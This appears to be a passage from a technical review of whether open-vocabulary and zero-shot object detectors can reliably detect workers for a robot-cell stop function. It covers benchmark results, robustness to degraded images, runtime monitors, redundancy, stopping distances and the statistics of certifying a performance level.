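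Clothing has received even less attention. *DICL-Qwen3VL* (2026), a paper on detecting workwear, warns that a model with general visual understanding may not recognise work clothes or draw bounding boxes consistently in industrial surroundings. The warning is reasonable, but the paper gives no miss rate for people in protective suits. None of the three zero-shot tests isolates the effect of camera position, lens dirt or a change of layout either, and none reports how often a model misses someone lying on a factory floor.

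### Tests on parts, waste and defects

There is roughly twice as much recent work on industrial objects, and zero-shot models do much worse in it.

*Are Open-Vocabulary Models Ready for Detection of MEP Elements on Construction Sites* (Abdalwhab, Imran and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on 8,885 pictures taken by a robot on a building site and labelled with ten kinds of mechanical, electrical and plumbing equipment. YOLO11 Nano, a very small detector fine-tuned on most of these pictures, found 90% of the objects in the rest. Grounding DINO, the best of three open-vocabulary models, found 8.4%. None of the three found any cable tray fittings. The researchers attribute the open-vocabulary models' poor results to their general-purpose training datasets, which contain few such parts.

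The gap is also large in waste sorting. *Robust and Label-Efficient Deep Waste Detection* (Abid, Muhammad and Khan, 2025) tested Grounding DINO on pictures from a working recycling plant, labelled for cardboard, metal, soft plastic and rigid plastic. With only the names of the four materials as a prompt, the model reached an mAP of 7.0. It reached 12.4 with prompts that a language model had rewritten, the best of which were chosen on a separate set of pictures. After fine-tuning on the plant's own pictures, the same model reached 51.6.

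Two larger benchmarks cover product defects such as scratches and cracks. *Zero-Shot Learning in Industrial Scenarios* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) introduced MMIO-80K, built from 18 industrial scenes. The paper's best model reached an AP of 24.7 on 35 kinds of defect absent from its training data, compared with 42.4 in a test on kinds it had been trained on. The same group's later benchmark, MMIOC-1M, has over a million samples. *Unification of Closed-Open Industrial Detection Scenarios* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best model on this benchmark scored 17.4 on unfamiliar defects and 41.3 on familiar ones. The four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, a more recent general model, scored 14.6 and 38.9.

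"Zero-shot" has a looser meaning in this field. The models in both benchmarks were first trained on other industrial defects, and a model straight from the supplier would lack that training. Zhou, Rehm and colleagues (2026), in *GenAU*, acknowledge that the term usually describes a shift to new product categories. They train their own model on one collection of defect images and test it on products from three others. These scores therefore probably overstate how well a model would perform if a builder used it without training it.

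A bigger model does not close the gap by itself. *PLaMo 2.1-VL Technical Report* (2026) gives results for recognising ten industrial tasks in factories that its models had not seen. Qwen3-VL, with 235 billion parameters, named the right task 45.8% of the time, while an eight-billion-parameter PLaMo model with extra training on tools reached 53.9%. Many of the errors occurred when hands, bodies or workpieces hid the tool.

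| Study | Target | Score | Best zero-shot | Best trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdalwhab and colleagues | Building equipment | Recall | 8.4% | 90% |
| Abid and colleagues | Waste | mAP | 13.5 | 51.6 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MMIO-80K | Defects | AP | 24.7 | 42.4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, MMIOC-1M | Defects | AP | 17.4 | 41.3 |

The two defect benchmarks use different defects in the last two columns, so part of their gap may reflect harder targets.

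These numbers for parts are a poor guide to how well detectors find people, because "person" is one of the most common words in collections of captioned pictures and "cable tray fitting" is one of the rarest. The forest study tested the same detectors on people and on lost belongings (clothes, hats, shoes, gloves and bags). OWLv2 scored 58 for people and an average of 17.6 for belongings. Fine-tuning tripled the score for belongings, to 54.6, but barely changed the one for people. The evidence on parts is a reason to train a detector that counts products, but it is much weaker evidence about the stop function, which has to detect people.

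### Degraded pictures and longer prompts

Dirt on a lens, motion and poor light all take detail out of a picture. Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Onion*, measured how much of its performance a detector keeps when this happens:

relative robustness = score on degraded pictures / score on clean pictures

One study added pixelation, motion blur and heat shimmer to standard test pictures of everyday objects and compared six families of open-vocabulary detectors. The drop in performance varied widely. Under pixelation, the smallest YOLO-World model's score fell from 37.5 to 5.3, or 14% of the original, while GLIP-T's fell from 46.6 to 26.2, or 56%. Within the GLEE family, at the same stage of training, the smallest version kept 54% of its score and the largest kept 88%.

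Robustness correlated only weakly to moderately with the amount of pretraining data (0.22 to 0.42) and more strongly with model size (0.66 to 0.78). Detectors with similar vision backbones (the part of the network that processes the picture) lost similar amounts of performance whatever their pretraining. These results give little support to the idea that broad pretraining by itself protects a detector from a dirty lens. They don't rule out a benefit from more data, however, because the correlations come from a few dozen models that differ in many ways at once.

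Prompts that mentioned the low resolution did very little to make up for the lost detail either. Detection of larger objects degraded less, which favours the packing cell. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and a camera four metres above the floor, shoulders half a metre wide and 1.5 metres above the floor span 200 pixels, and Pathak and colleagues count anything above 96 by 96 pixels as large. However, none of their three main distortions is real dust on glass, and a lump of dust may hide a worker completely instead of blurring the whole scene.

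The list of labels can reduce detection accuracy as much as a poor picture does. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, prompted Grounding DINO with 80 categories at once, and it detected 218 of 86,558 objects. When the prompt listed only the categories present in each picture, about three on average, its F1 rose roughly fifteenfold. The second test requires knowing in advance which categories are in the picture. A stop function has an easier task because it needs only one category.

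Even so, a longer prompt sometimes works better. In the forest study, GLIP's AP for people was 48.6 with the prompt "person" and 58.7 when the prompt also named gloves, with the same people and scoring method in both tests. GLIP, Grounding DINO and OmDet-Turbo combine the text with the image before they score a box, so every word in the prompt can affect every result. OWLv2 processes the two separately, and its AP for people stayed at 58.0 whatever else the prompt named.

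Kim, Lee and colleagues point out that two prompts can have nearly the same AP and still miss different people. This is a good argument for using a detector built like OWLv2 in a safety function. If someone in production adds a label, the scores for "person" stay the same, although the worker's box may still get the new label.

### Where the pretrained model holds up better

A trained detector may lose its lead when conditions differ from those it trained on. YOLO11 Nano reached 90% recall on the building site, but its training and test pictures came from the same site and the same robot. Abdalwhab and colleagues did not test it at another site. In the posture study, YOLO11s found 87.5% of the people in the real pictures used to set its threshold, but only 54.6% of the standing figures in the rendered scenes. It was trained on only 200 pictures, so a larger training set might have improved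 its results.

Pathak and colleagues again provide the clearest counter-evidence. They trained all 232 million parameters of GLIP-T on BDD-100K, a large set of pictures from American roads. They then tested it on DAWN, a set of bad-weather traffic pictures which the model had not trained on, and on COCO, a standard collection with 80 everyday categories. They also tried TK0, a method that freezes the entire model and trains only 1.6 million new parameters added to its vision backbone.

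| Test pictures | Zero-shot | Whole model trained | Light add-on (TK0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDD-100K, all conditions | 31.4 | 66.4 | 45.1 |
| DAWN, fog | 32.6 | 31.6 | 35.3 |
| DAWN, rain | 40.5 | 36.4 | 42.3 |
| DAWN, sand | 49.8 | 45.2 | 50.1 |
| DAWN, all conditions | 33.8 | 36.0 | 32.5 |
| COCO | 46.6 | 3.0 | 43.2 |

Full training more than doubled the model's score on the roads it had trained on. On DAWN, a different dataset, its overall score rose slightly, but it did worse than the unmodified version in fog, rain and sand. In a plant, the overall gain does not make up for such losses if someone could get hurt in one of those conditions.

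The fall on COCO from 46.6 to 3.0 may be less severe than it looks, because the score is an average over 80 categories. A model that scored 30 on eight kinds of road user and vehicle and zero on everything else would average exactly 3.0. Its detection of people might therefore be largely intact, although the average could also be 3.0 if the model always missed them.

Results on a set of blurred and partly hidden faces followed the same pattern as the weather results. After training on ordinary captioned photographs, the full model's AP fell from 12.0 to 10.9. With the light add-on and a second small module, it rose to 13.2. The differences are small and the scores low, but the test is relevant here because it involves people.

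The sceptics are still partly right. In the one direct comparison of postures, the pretrained model lost about as much performance as the trained one, so a builder who needs to detect crouching workers cannot rely on pretraining. The case for pretraining is stronger in weather and clutter, where heavy fine-tuning may remove some of its benefit.

For the packing cell, this suggests fine-tuning the model lightly, if at all, and keeping the supplier's original as a reference. After a change of layout or season, engineers can run both versions on the same newly labelled pictures and list the misses by posture, clothing and visibility. If the fine-tuned version misses people the original finds, the site training has narrowed the range of people it detects. If both miss the same people, neither the pretraining nor the site pictures covered them, and the engineers need more pictures of that group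 or a different sensor.

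## Whether monitors and fallbacks catch the errors

All the detectors in these tests missed some people. A builder who still wants to rely on one can add a monitor, which looks for signs that the detector is wrong, and a fallback, which takes over when the monitor finds any. The monitor has to react before the worker reaches the arm, and the fallback has to leave the worker safe.

### Why a missed person is hard to notice

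When the detector raises a false alarm, it reports a box with a position, a size and a score, and other software can check whether these are plausible. For example, a box four metres tall can't be a person. When the detector misses the only person on the floor, it returns an empty list, which is identical to the correct output when nobody is there. In the packing cell, the worker is present for 16 minutes of an eight-hour shift, so the list should be empty about 97% of the time. If the detector misses the worker in one in a thousand pictures that show the worker, about one empty list in 29,000 is wrong.

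Detections that score below the threshold can help a little. If the bent worker scores 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, a monitor that reads the discarded boxes can slow the arm for anything above 0.2. The monitor can't catch a miss in which no region around the worker scores higher than bare floor.

*TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested confidence scores as a warning of missed objects, using recorded street scenes and a detector that works on lidar data (distances measured with laser pulses). In 918 of 6,019 test frames, the detector missed at least one road user in the corridor ahead of the car. A monitor that ranked frames as riskier when their highest confidence score was lower did worse than chance at identifying the frames with a miss. This is probably because those frames tend to be crowded, so some other object gets a high score. This would not happen with only one worker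 in an industrial cell, but with two, a high score for one is no evidence that the detector has found the other.

### A simple controller that takes over

In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha proposed for control systems, a complex controller runs the machine while a simple one, whose behaviour engineers can verify, stands by. A switch keeps checking whether the simple controller could still bring the machine to a safe state, and hands over control at the last point where it could. The switch therefore does not need to find the model's mistake. If a learned planner moved the arm in the packing cell, the switch would calculate whether the brakes could still stop the arm inside its permitted space, and apply them at the last moment when they could.

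This design catches any bad command, whatever its cause, as long as the switch receives the true state of the machine and its surroundings. If the switch takes the worker's position from the detector, and the detector misses the worker, the switch will compute that the situation is safe.

*Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) closes this gap for self-driving cars with a second source of information. A neural network finds and classifies objects, while a separate safety layer uses lidar and a geometric algorithm to find anything that sticks up from the road. The safety layer brakes the car if it finds an obstacle in the car's path that the network missed. It does not classify the obstacle, because a car that avoids all obstacles also avoids people.

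The geometric algorithm also comes with a guarantee that no learned detector can offer. It always detects an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the settings. Suppose k is 0.02 and b is 0.1 metres. A person lying on the ground, 0.25 metres high, is then certain to be detected up to 7.5 metres away. From that distance and the braking performance, engineers can work out the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time.

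Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, tested the design in a driving simulator by making the network miss a parked obstacle. The car hit the obstacle in all ten runs without the safety layer and in none with it. When they moved the obstacle into the neighbouring lane, where it was harmless, the safety layer still stopped the car in nine runs out of ten. The packing cell also stops needlessly for pallets.

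To reduce these halts, the team let the safety layer use the network's lane detection and react more gently to obstacles in other lanes. The car then finished seven of ten runs. The team proves that this change preserves the protection against missed obstacles, as long as the lane detection is correct and independent of the obstacle detection. That independence is doubtful in practice because, although neither output feeds into the other, one network produces both from the same sensor data, so glare or dirt could cause errors in both at once.

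The guarantee also assumes that the sensors work and that obstacles stand still or move away. A worker may walk towards the arm, so a robot cell has to allow for walking speed, as conventional safeguards already do. They use a rated sensor and a fail-safe controller to stop the arm regardless of the detector's output, which is in effect Perception Simplex applied to a fixed machine instead of a car.

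### Rules that check the model's output

A checker compares the detector's output over time with written rules. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) write such rules in a formal language and generate small monitoring programs from them. Their main rule covers anyone the detector classifies as a pedestrian within 30 metres ahead of a car. While that person stays in the area, the detector must report them with a confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames.

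The monitor checked the rule in a driving simulator with YOLOv4, a conventional detector, and raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. Another 100 runs added rain, fog, low sun and street furniture that partly hid pedestrians. The detector broke the rule in 31 of these without any sign of a fault, and the monitor caught 29 of the 31 failures (94%). In one, the car turned into low sun and the detector lost a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor had been tracking that pedestrian and raised the alarm when they vanished from the detections without leaving the area.

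In the two failures the monitor missed, the detector had confidently labelled a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, and no rule covered that error. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose adding a rule, but their example rule depends on whether the object is truly a pedestrian, and a running system doesn't have that information.

The monitor caught 94% of the failures, but there were only 31, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 79% and 99%. The researchers also counted a run as a failure when the detector broke the same rule that the monitor checks, so the high rate is partly a result of how they defined failure. They give no false-alarm count for the difficult runs.

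A similar rule would still be worth having in the packing cell. It would allow a person to disappear from the list only at the edge of the floor. If the worker trips and the detector does not recognise someone lying down, the rule stops the arm until somebody resets it. But it can't protect a cleaner in a hooded suit whom the detector has never recognised, because it only covers people already on the list.

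### Monitors that look for unfamiliar pictures

Other monitors check the operating conditions, the input image or the network's internal state. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested one of each on a detector that finds runways for landing aircraft.

- An operating-condition monitor checks measurements against the declared limits, here the aircraft's position and angle. In a robot cell it could be a light meter.
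- An out-of-distribution monitor compares the picture with the training pictures. This one measures brightness, saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixel values are) and the amount of edges, and rejects a picture if any of the four is extreme by the standard of the training set.
- A model-behaviour monitor compares values inside the network with those it recorded during correct detections.

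The detector made errors on 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic pictures. The three monitors together rejected about half of those pictures, but also 39% of the pictures the detector had processed correctly. The model-behaviour monitor alone rejected only 8% of the correctly processed pictures, but it caught just a fifth of the errors. Dario and colleagues conclude that so many false rejections rule out use in safety-critical systems for now.

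Landing is also an easier case than the packing cell in that every test picture shows a runway, so an empty list of detections is itself suspicious. The model-behaviour monitor takes its values from the detector's boxes, so it has none to compare when the list is empty.

The team then degraded the pictures. At the highest of three levels of added brightness, the out-of-distribution monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected every picture. Under medium frosted-glass blur, the detector failed on 38.6% of pictures and the monitor caught about one failure in six. That blur is probably the test's closest match to a dusty lens.

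An out-of-distribution monitor needs the training pictures as a reference, and the builder of the packing cell doesn't have them for a zero-shot model. The builder could use the test pictures from the site instead, and the monitor would then flag scenes unlike those used to test the detector. That is useful after a change of lighting or layout, but it would be little help in detecting a worker who is bending down, because bending hardly changes the brightness or colour of the whole picture.

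Yatbaz and colleagues trained a monitor specifically for missed objects. It summarises values from two layers inside the detector, using statistics such as averages and maxima, and passes the summaries of four successive frames to a small neural network. Because it does not rely on the detector's boxes, it can work even when the detector reports no objects. Using four frames worked better than judging each frame alone. But when set to catch 95% of the frames with a miss, the monitor raised a false alarm in 76% of the others. At a setting that caught only half the misses, the false-alarm rate was still 24%.

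Even a low false-alarm rate can stop a robot cell often. A camera taking 30 pictures a second takes 864,000 in an eight-hour shift. One false alarm in 10,000 pictures would stop the arm 86 times if the alarms were spread evenly. At half a minute per stop, the cell would lose 43 minutes, nearly twice what it loses to pallets. Real alarms tend to come in bursts, which would reduce the number of stops, but the false-alarm rates of the monitors above are thousands of times too high to be usable.

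### Looking for arms and legs

A detector that misses a whole person may still recognise a hand or a foot. *Preventing Errors in Person Detection* (Schwaiger, Matic and colleagues, 2023) uses this to cross-check one detector that detects people against another that detects eight kinds of body part, including heads, torsos and lower legs. If a body part lies outside every box around a person, the monitor warns that the first detector has missed somebody. Fraunhofer IKS's *Dependable Person Detection* offers the method to industry for detecting people who are partly hidden or in unusual postures.

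The team tested three types of detector on two collections of everyday photographs. Among the images with at least one missed person, the body-part check flagged 33 to 44%. When the second detector looked for whole people instead, it flagged only 3 to 23%. A single model trained on both people and body parts flagged the most, 45 to 52%, and took less computing power than running two models.

The best version of the monitor still raises no alarm for about half the images in which the detector missed someone. The test may understate how well the method could work in a robot cell, because photographs of crowds are harder. If a missed person's arm overlaps the box around a neighbour, the monitor assigns the arm to the neighbour, which can't happen with only one worker on the floor. On the other hand, the detectors in the test were weak and missed somebody in about 30% of images. A stronger detector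 would miss fewer people, but the monitor might catch a smaller share of those misses, because the people's arms and legs might be hard to see too.

| Monitor | Test scenes | Errors caught | False alarms when the detector was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule on steady detection (Yang and Wang) | Simulated driving | 94% | None in 100 ordinary runs |
| Three monitors together (Dario and colleagues) | Synthetic runway pictures | 48% | 39% |
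| Values inside the detector (Yatbaz and colleagues) | Street scenes, lidar | 95% (chosen setting) | 76% |
| Separate body-part detector (Schwaiger and colleagues) | Everyday photographs | 33–44% | 3–8% |
| Second person detector (Schwaiger and colleagues) | Everyday photographs | 3–23% | 0.3–5% |

In the last two rows, an error is a missed person, and a false alarm is a warning on an image with no missed person. None of the five tests was done in a factory, and the monitored detectors were all conventional, so the tests only suggest the results a builder might get with a zero-shot model.

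### Two models that miss the same people

Engineers often achieve high reliability by duplicating a part. Suppose the arm stops if either of two models reports a person, and each model misses one entry in a thousand. If the misses are independent, both models miss the same entry once in a million. Now suppose that a share β of each model's misses has a cause that also makes the other model fail. With m as the miss rate of one model, the chance that both miss is

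P(both miss) = βm + (1 − β)²m²

The first term quickly dominates. The table applies the formula to the packing cell with two entries an hour.

| Share of common misses (β) | Both models miss, per entry | Per hour | Average time between double misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 57 years |
| 10% | 1 in 9,920 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 207 days |
| 50% | 1 in 2,000 | 10⁻³ | 42 days |
| 100% (one model would do) | 1 in 1,000 | 2 × 10⁻³ | 21 days |

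If the two models' misses were independent, the pair would fall within the range for PL c. If a tenth of the misses were common to both models, the pair would fail a hundred times as often and wouldn't even reach PL a. Ding and colleagues treat 10% as a cautious estimate for redundant hardware, but two vision models could easily share a larger fraction of their misses.

Two models can miss the same worker even if they share no code or weights, because some scenes are hard for both. Suppose the worker crouches behind a pallet in one entry out of a hundred, and each model misses a tenth of those entries but never misses anyone else. Each model then misses one entry in a thousand overall. If their misses were independent across all entries, both would fail in one entry in a million. But even if their misses are unrelated among the crouching workers, both fail in 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 of entries,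 or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times as often.

Shared pretraining data makes this worse. If two suppliers collect captioned pictures from the web and filter out people in awkward poses, both models will have been trained on few pictures of crouching workers. This fits the weak result from Schwaiger and colleagues' second person detector, which was trained on the same pictures as the first and rarely found anyone the first had missed. Detecting body parts instead worked better, even with the same pictures, so a different task may add more diversity than a second model of the same kind.

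Neural networks could make related errors even when they used different sources of data, according to preliminary results in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help to Test for Super-Human Automated Driving Performance?* (2021). These findings do not apply directly to sensors that work on different physical principles, such as cameras and radar.

An engineer can measure the overlap before choosing a pair. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) defines a measure called coverage of error:

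coverage = 1 − average share of errors common to all models

Two models might each miss ten workers in a test set of 1,000 pictures with one worker in each. If six of those misses are shared, the pair's coverage is 0.994. If the models' errors were independent, both would miss the worker in only 0.1 pictures on average, for a coverage of 0.9999. The pair with six shared misses therefore leaves 60 times as many workers unprotected. Coverage measured this way applies only to the scenes in the test set.

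A second computer helps against hardware faults. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a camera system, aiming for category 3 and PL d, with two matching computers that monitor each other's supply voltage and exchange regular signals. They tested it by injecting faults, but none of these was a failure to detect a person. The system detected a hung AI processor in 2 milliseconds and a voltage drop in 38 milliseconds, but took two seconds to detect a sensor fault. When one computer had to reboot, the other ran alone for about 40 seconds.

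### Pairing the model with a range sensor

A certified range sensor misses people for different reasons than a camera model does. An ultrasonic sensor is unaffected by low sun, grey overalls or whether a crouching body looks like a person, but it has trouble detecting fur and foam, which a camera can see. Both can still fail together, for example if a tall pallet blocks their views, the power fails or a forklift knocks over the mast that holds them.

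In the simplest arrangement, the model can only add stops or slowdowns to those the range sensor triggers, so a confident miss leaves the system as safe as it would be without the model. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safety Net* describes a lean version of this, in which camera-based person detection is an assistance system added to conventional safeguards such as light barriers.

A more ambitious builder might use the model to avoid stopping the arm for pallets. For each object the range sensor finds, the software would keep the arm running only if the model had placed a box labelled as a pallet at the measured position. An empty list from the model would then go from being the hardest case to the easiest, because any object without a label stops the arm.

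As with muting, though, the model becomes part of the safety function, and the danger is that it labels a bent-over worker as a pallet. Comparing the object's height and width with those of a known pallet would catch some of these errors, but it would fail if the worker stood so close to a real pallet that the sensor merged the two into one object.

### How far the worker walks before the arm stops

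A monitor or detector that reacts correctly can still react too late. ISO 13855 gives the minimum distance between the edge of the detection zone and the hazard as

S = K × T + C

where K is the approach speed (1.6 metres per second for a walking person), T the total time until the machine is still, and C an allowance for how far somebody can reach before the sensor detects them.

Suppose the packing cell now has a faster camera and a lighter arm. The detector takes 0.12 seconds to process a picture, the software waits until five pictures in a row show a person, and the arm stops in 0.5 seconds.

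| Step | Time | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|
| Processing a picture | 0.12 s | 0.19 m |
| Five confirming pictures at 30 a second | 0.17 s | 0.27 m |
| Stopping the arm | 0.50 s | 0.80 m |
| Total | 0.79 s | 1.26 m |

The stop zone must therefore extend 1.26 metres before the builder adds anything else. A controller delay of 0.05 seconds adds 0.08 metres. For a light curtain, C equals 8 × (d − 14), where d is the resolution in millimetres, so a 30-millimetre resolution adds 128 millimetres. A camera model has no such resolution, so the builder might set C to the reach of an outstretched arm, for which ISO 13855 has long used 0.85 metres. That brings the zone to about 2.2 metres. Errors in estimating the worker's position on the floor add to this distance.

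The calculation also assumes that the computer can start on a new picture before finishing the last one. If it handles them one at a time, five pictures take 0.6 seconds and the worker walks 1.76 metres instead of 1.26.

Waiting for five detections in a row before stopping the machine prevents needless stops, but it causes the longest delays for the people the detector recognises least reliably, because each miss restarts the count. If the detector finds an upright worker in 95% of pictures and the misses are independent, it takes about six pictures on average to reach five in a row. For a crouching worker found in 70% of pictures, it takes 16 or 17. The extra 0.38 seconds add 0.6 metres to the protective zone, and because this is based on an average, a zone of that size would still be too small about a third of the time. A builder who cares more about misses than needless stops would have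 the machine stop at the first detection.

Huang and colleagues measured an average of 35 to 40 milliseconds from camera to decision in their two-computer system, with a maximum of 58. They ran 10,000 cycles, which is less than six minutes of operation at 30 frames per second. A longer delay could easily occur during a shift, so a safety function needs a timer, like the one in their design, that stops the arm whenever the computer exceeds its time limit.

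If the builder relies on a monitor to catch the detector's misses, the zone must also allow for the monitor's reaction time. A monitor that stops the arm only after ten frames in which the detector doesn't find the worker adds a third of a second to the reaction time, and so 0.53 metres to the zone. The zone must include that distance even if the detector usually responds sooner.

### When stopping is itself dangerous

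All these designs end in a stop, which is usually right for the bolted arm. But if the arm has pinned a worker against a pallet, braking and holding its position keeps the worker pinned, so somebody needs a way to move the arm by hand.

Legged robots raise a more basic problem because they can be dangerous without power, whereas most machine safety assumes that an unpowered machine is harmless. Ding and colleagues call the failure of this assumption in walking robots the "fail-passive gap". A humanoid without power falls over, possibly onto the person it stopped for. To be safe, it has to stand still and balance, which takes power, working sensors and a working control program for as long as somebody is near.

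The robot may not be able to reach that state at once. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but if the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, it generally has to finish the step before it can stand still, and braking harder can make it fall. The separation distance must therefore cover the worst moment in the stride. The Unitree G1 in the study took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds to stop. The researchers put the worst-case response of the whole chain at about 1.1 seconds, which seems to include only the radio link's usual delay. If the link takes the full 0.19 seconds its timer permits, the total is 1.27 seconds. A person covers two metres in that time, and the robot may also be walking towards them.

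Ding and colleagues also interrupted the link in four ways, such as switching off the access point, three times each. The robot came to a stable standstill within 1.3 seconds every time. These twelve successes are encouraging, but a robot that fell in one stop out of five would still have about a 7% chance of passing all twelve trials. The balancing software has no established failure rate, and the computer that runs it is not safety-rated.

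False alarms are more dangerous on a humanoid than on the bolted arm. A needless stop on the arm loses half a minute of production, but a humanoid may fall each time it stops. A monitor that stops the robot at every doubtful image could therefore injure people whom the detector had correctly identified. Until somebody can certify the balancing software, a builder would do better to keep people out of falling range and limit the robot's walking speed.

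## What it would take to prove a safety integrity level

A builder who wants the detector to protect people without a safety-rated sensor as backup has to claim a performance level (PL) or safety integrity level (SIL) for it. The packing cell needs PL d, which means a dangerous failure rate (PFH) of less than one per million hours. It is disputed whether anyone can support such a figure for recognising people.

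### What PFH counts

IEC's *average frequency of a dangerous failure per hour*, a dictionary entry taken from IEC 62061, defines PFH as how often a control system fails dangerously in performing its safety function, averaged over a period. This includes failures to detect people, because a stop function that doesn't react to a worker has failed dangerously, whatever the reason.

The usual calculation of PFH, the probability of a dangerous failure per hour, focuses on hardware and doesn't include how often a working model misses a person. *Hardware Reliability Metrics*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, presents PFH as a target for random hardware failures. Under ISO 13849, PFH depends on each channel's mean time to dangerous failure, the diagnostic coverage, the share of common-cause failures, the mission time and wear. In a 2026 draft, ISO adds soft errors, in which a stored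 bit flips although the chip is undamaged.

Suppose a camera and its computer have a certified PFH of 10⁻⁷, a tenth of the limit for PL d. If the model running on that computer misses one worker in ten, the PFH doesn't change and the certificate can still be correct, because no part has broken. At two entries an hour, that is 0.2 misses an hour, two million times the certified figure.

Some engineers go further and argue that statistics have no place here at all, since IEC 61508 classes every software failure as systematic. *IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling* rejects this. Software that fails on an input will always fail on it, but the inputs arrive partly by chance, so the failures do too. The same work identifies PFH with the rate of a Poisson process, the standard model for events that occur at random at a constant average rate. An engineer could therefore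 add the missed detections to the hardware figure:

total PFH = hardware PFH + entries per hour × misses per entry

The difficulty is finding evidence for the last term.

IEC 61508 has a second scale, but it doesn't suit the packing cell, because it covers functions that a plant needs no more than once a year and the cell needs its stop function twice an hour. On that scale, SIL 2 requires an average probability of failure on demand below one in 100, so a detector that finds 99.5% of the people who enter might seem to qualify. In the packing cell, one miss in 200 entries would mean a missed worker every 100 hours.

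### Three million hours without a miss

Suppose a detector has run for T hours without missing anyone. If misses occur independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of such a clean run is e^(−λT). A 95% confidence limit rules out every rate at which a clean run would have had less than a 5% chance:

e^(−λT) = 0.05

λ = −ln(0.05) / T = 2.996 / T ≈ 3 / T

To bring this limit down to 10⁻⁶ per hour, T has to be about 3 million hours. That is 342 years of continuous operation for one device, or 3.4 years for a hundred devices.

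| PL | Upper limit per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Device-years | Time with 100 cells running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 3.4 | 12 days |
| b | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 | 4 months |
| c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 1 million | 114 | 14 months |
| d | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 342 | 3.4 years |
| e | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,420 | 34 years |

In these figures, the perception model takes up the entire allowed failure rate, which leaves none for the camera, the controller and the brakes. If the builder reserves half of that rate for them, the number of hours needed to prove the model's share doubles.

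The detector also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. One that missed someone once in a million hours would pass the PL d test only one time in 20. For a 90% chance, it could miss someone no more than about once in 28 million hours. Engineers can plan a test that allows one miss, but it takes 4.74 million hours, or 541 device-years.

The problem predates learned models. Butler and Finelli examined it at NASA for software such as flight controls in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A typical target was a one-in-a-billion chance of failure in a ten-hour mission. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for more than a million years on average before the first failure, and 10,000 copies would run for 114 years. Butler and Finelli called failure rates below 10⁻⁷ per hour "ultrareliability" and those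 from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻³ "moderate". PL e is in the ultrareliable range, but PL d is in the moderate range, so a large manufacturer with many identical cells could conceivably test for it.

In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood concluded that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified. Performance level (PL) b looks like a realistic target for a detector, and Kurzidem and colleagues chose it for their production hall.

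### From hours to entries

The PFH limit is easier to picture as misses per entry. A busier cell that people enter ten times an hour, with an arm slow enough to step away from, also needs PL d, because the frequent exposure offsets the safety benefit of the slower arm.

misses per entry = 10⁻⁶ per hour / 10 entries per hour = 10⁻⁷

The detector must miss fewer than one entry in ten million, and showing this takes 30 million entries without a miss. In the packing cell, which people enter twice an hour, the limit is one miss in two million entries, and the test takes 6 million entries without a miss. Each test takes 3 million hours if the engineers wait for people to walk in.

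They can speed this up by staging entries. With one every ten seconds, the 30 million entries for the busier cell take 9.5 years instead of 342, and ten test cells would finish in less than one. Butler and Finelli show why only some systems benefit. The expected time to the first failure is

test time = time per trial × trials per hour in use / failure rate per hour

A flight computer processes ten or more inputs a second in use, so testers can hardly go any faster. People enter a robot cell only ten times an hour, so testers could present entries much faster than they occur in use. The obstacle is arranging 30 million entries by real people with realistic variety in clothing, posture and light.

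### Why video frames are not separate trials

Pictures from the same visit can't be counted as separate trials because, as with Fraunhofer's nine pictures in a row, misses within a visit are not independent. A thousand pictures of a worker bent over the pallet contain little more information than one. A camera at 30 pictures a second takes 30 million pictures in less than 12 days, so the test for the busier cell would be over within a fortnight if each picture were a trial. In the packing cell, only about a million of those pictures would show the worker, and they would come from 556 visits.

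If each visit counts as one trial, 12 days without a miss show only that the detector misses fewer than about one visit in 185. That upper bound equals 0.011 misses an hour, nearly 11,000 times the limit for PL d.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) applies a similar rule to monitors in self-driving cars. It counts each decision by the monitor as one trial, however many camera or lidar samples went into it, but adds that successive decisions are still only approximately independent.

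The same is true of visits. One worker may wear the same unfamiliar rain jacket all day. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two numbers, the probability x of a miss and the probability r that another miss follows it. The chance of n clean entries in a row is then

(1 − x) × [1 − (1 − r)x / (1 − x)]ⁿ⁻¹

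For rare misses this is close to e^(−(1 − r)nx), so the 95% limit becomes

x ≈ 3 / [(1 − r)n]

Misses now come in runs with an average length of 1 / (1 − r). If the jacket hides its wearer on all 16 entries of a shift, and most misses happen this way, the packing cell needs 16 times as much testing, or 48 million hours. If r is 1, a million entries without a miss provide no more evidence than one. Salako and Zhao warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".

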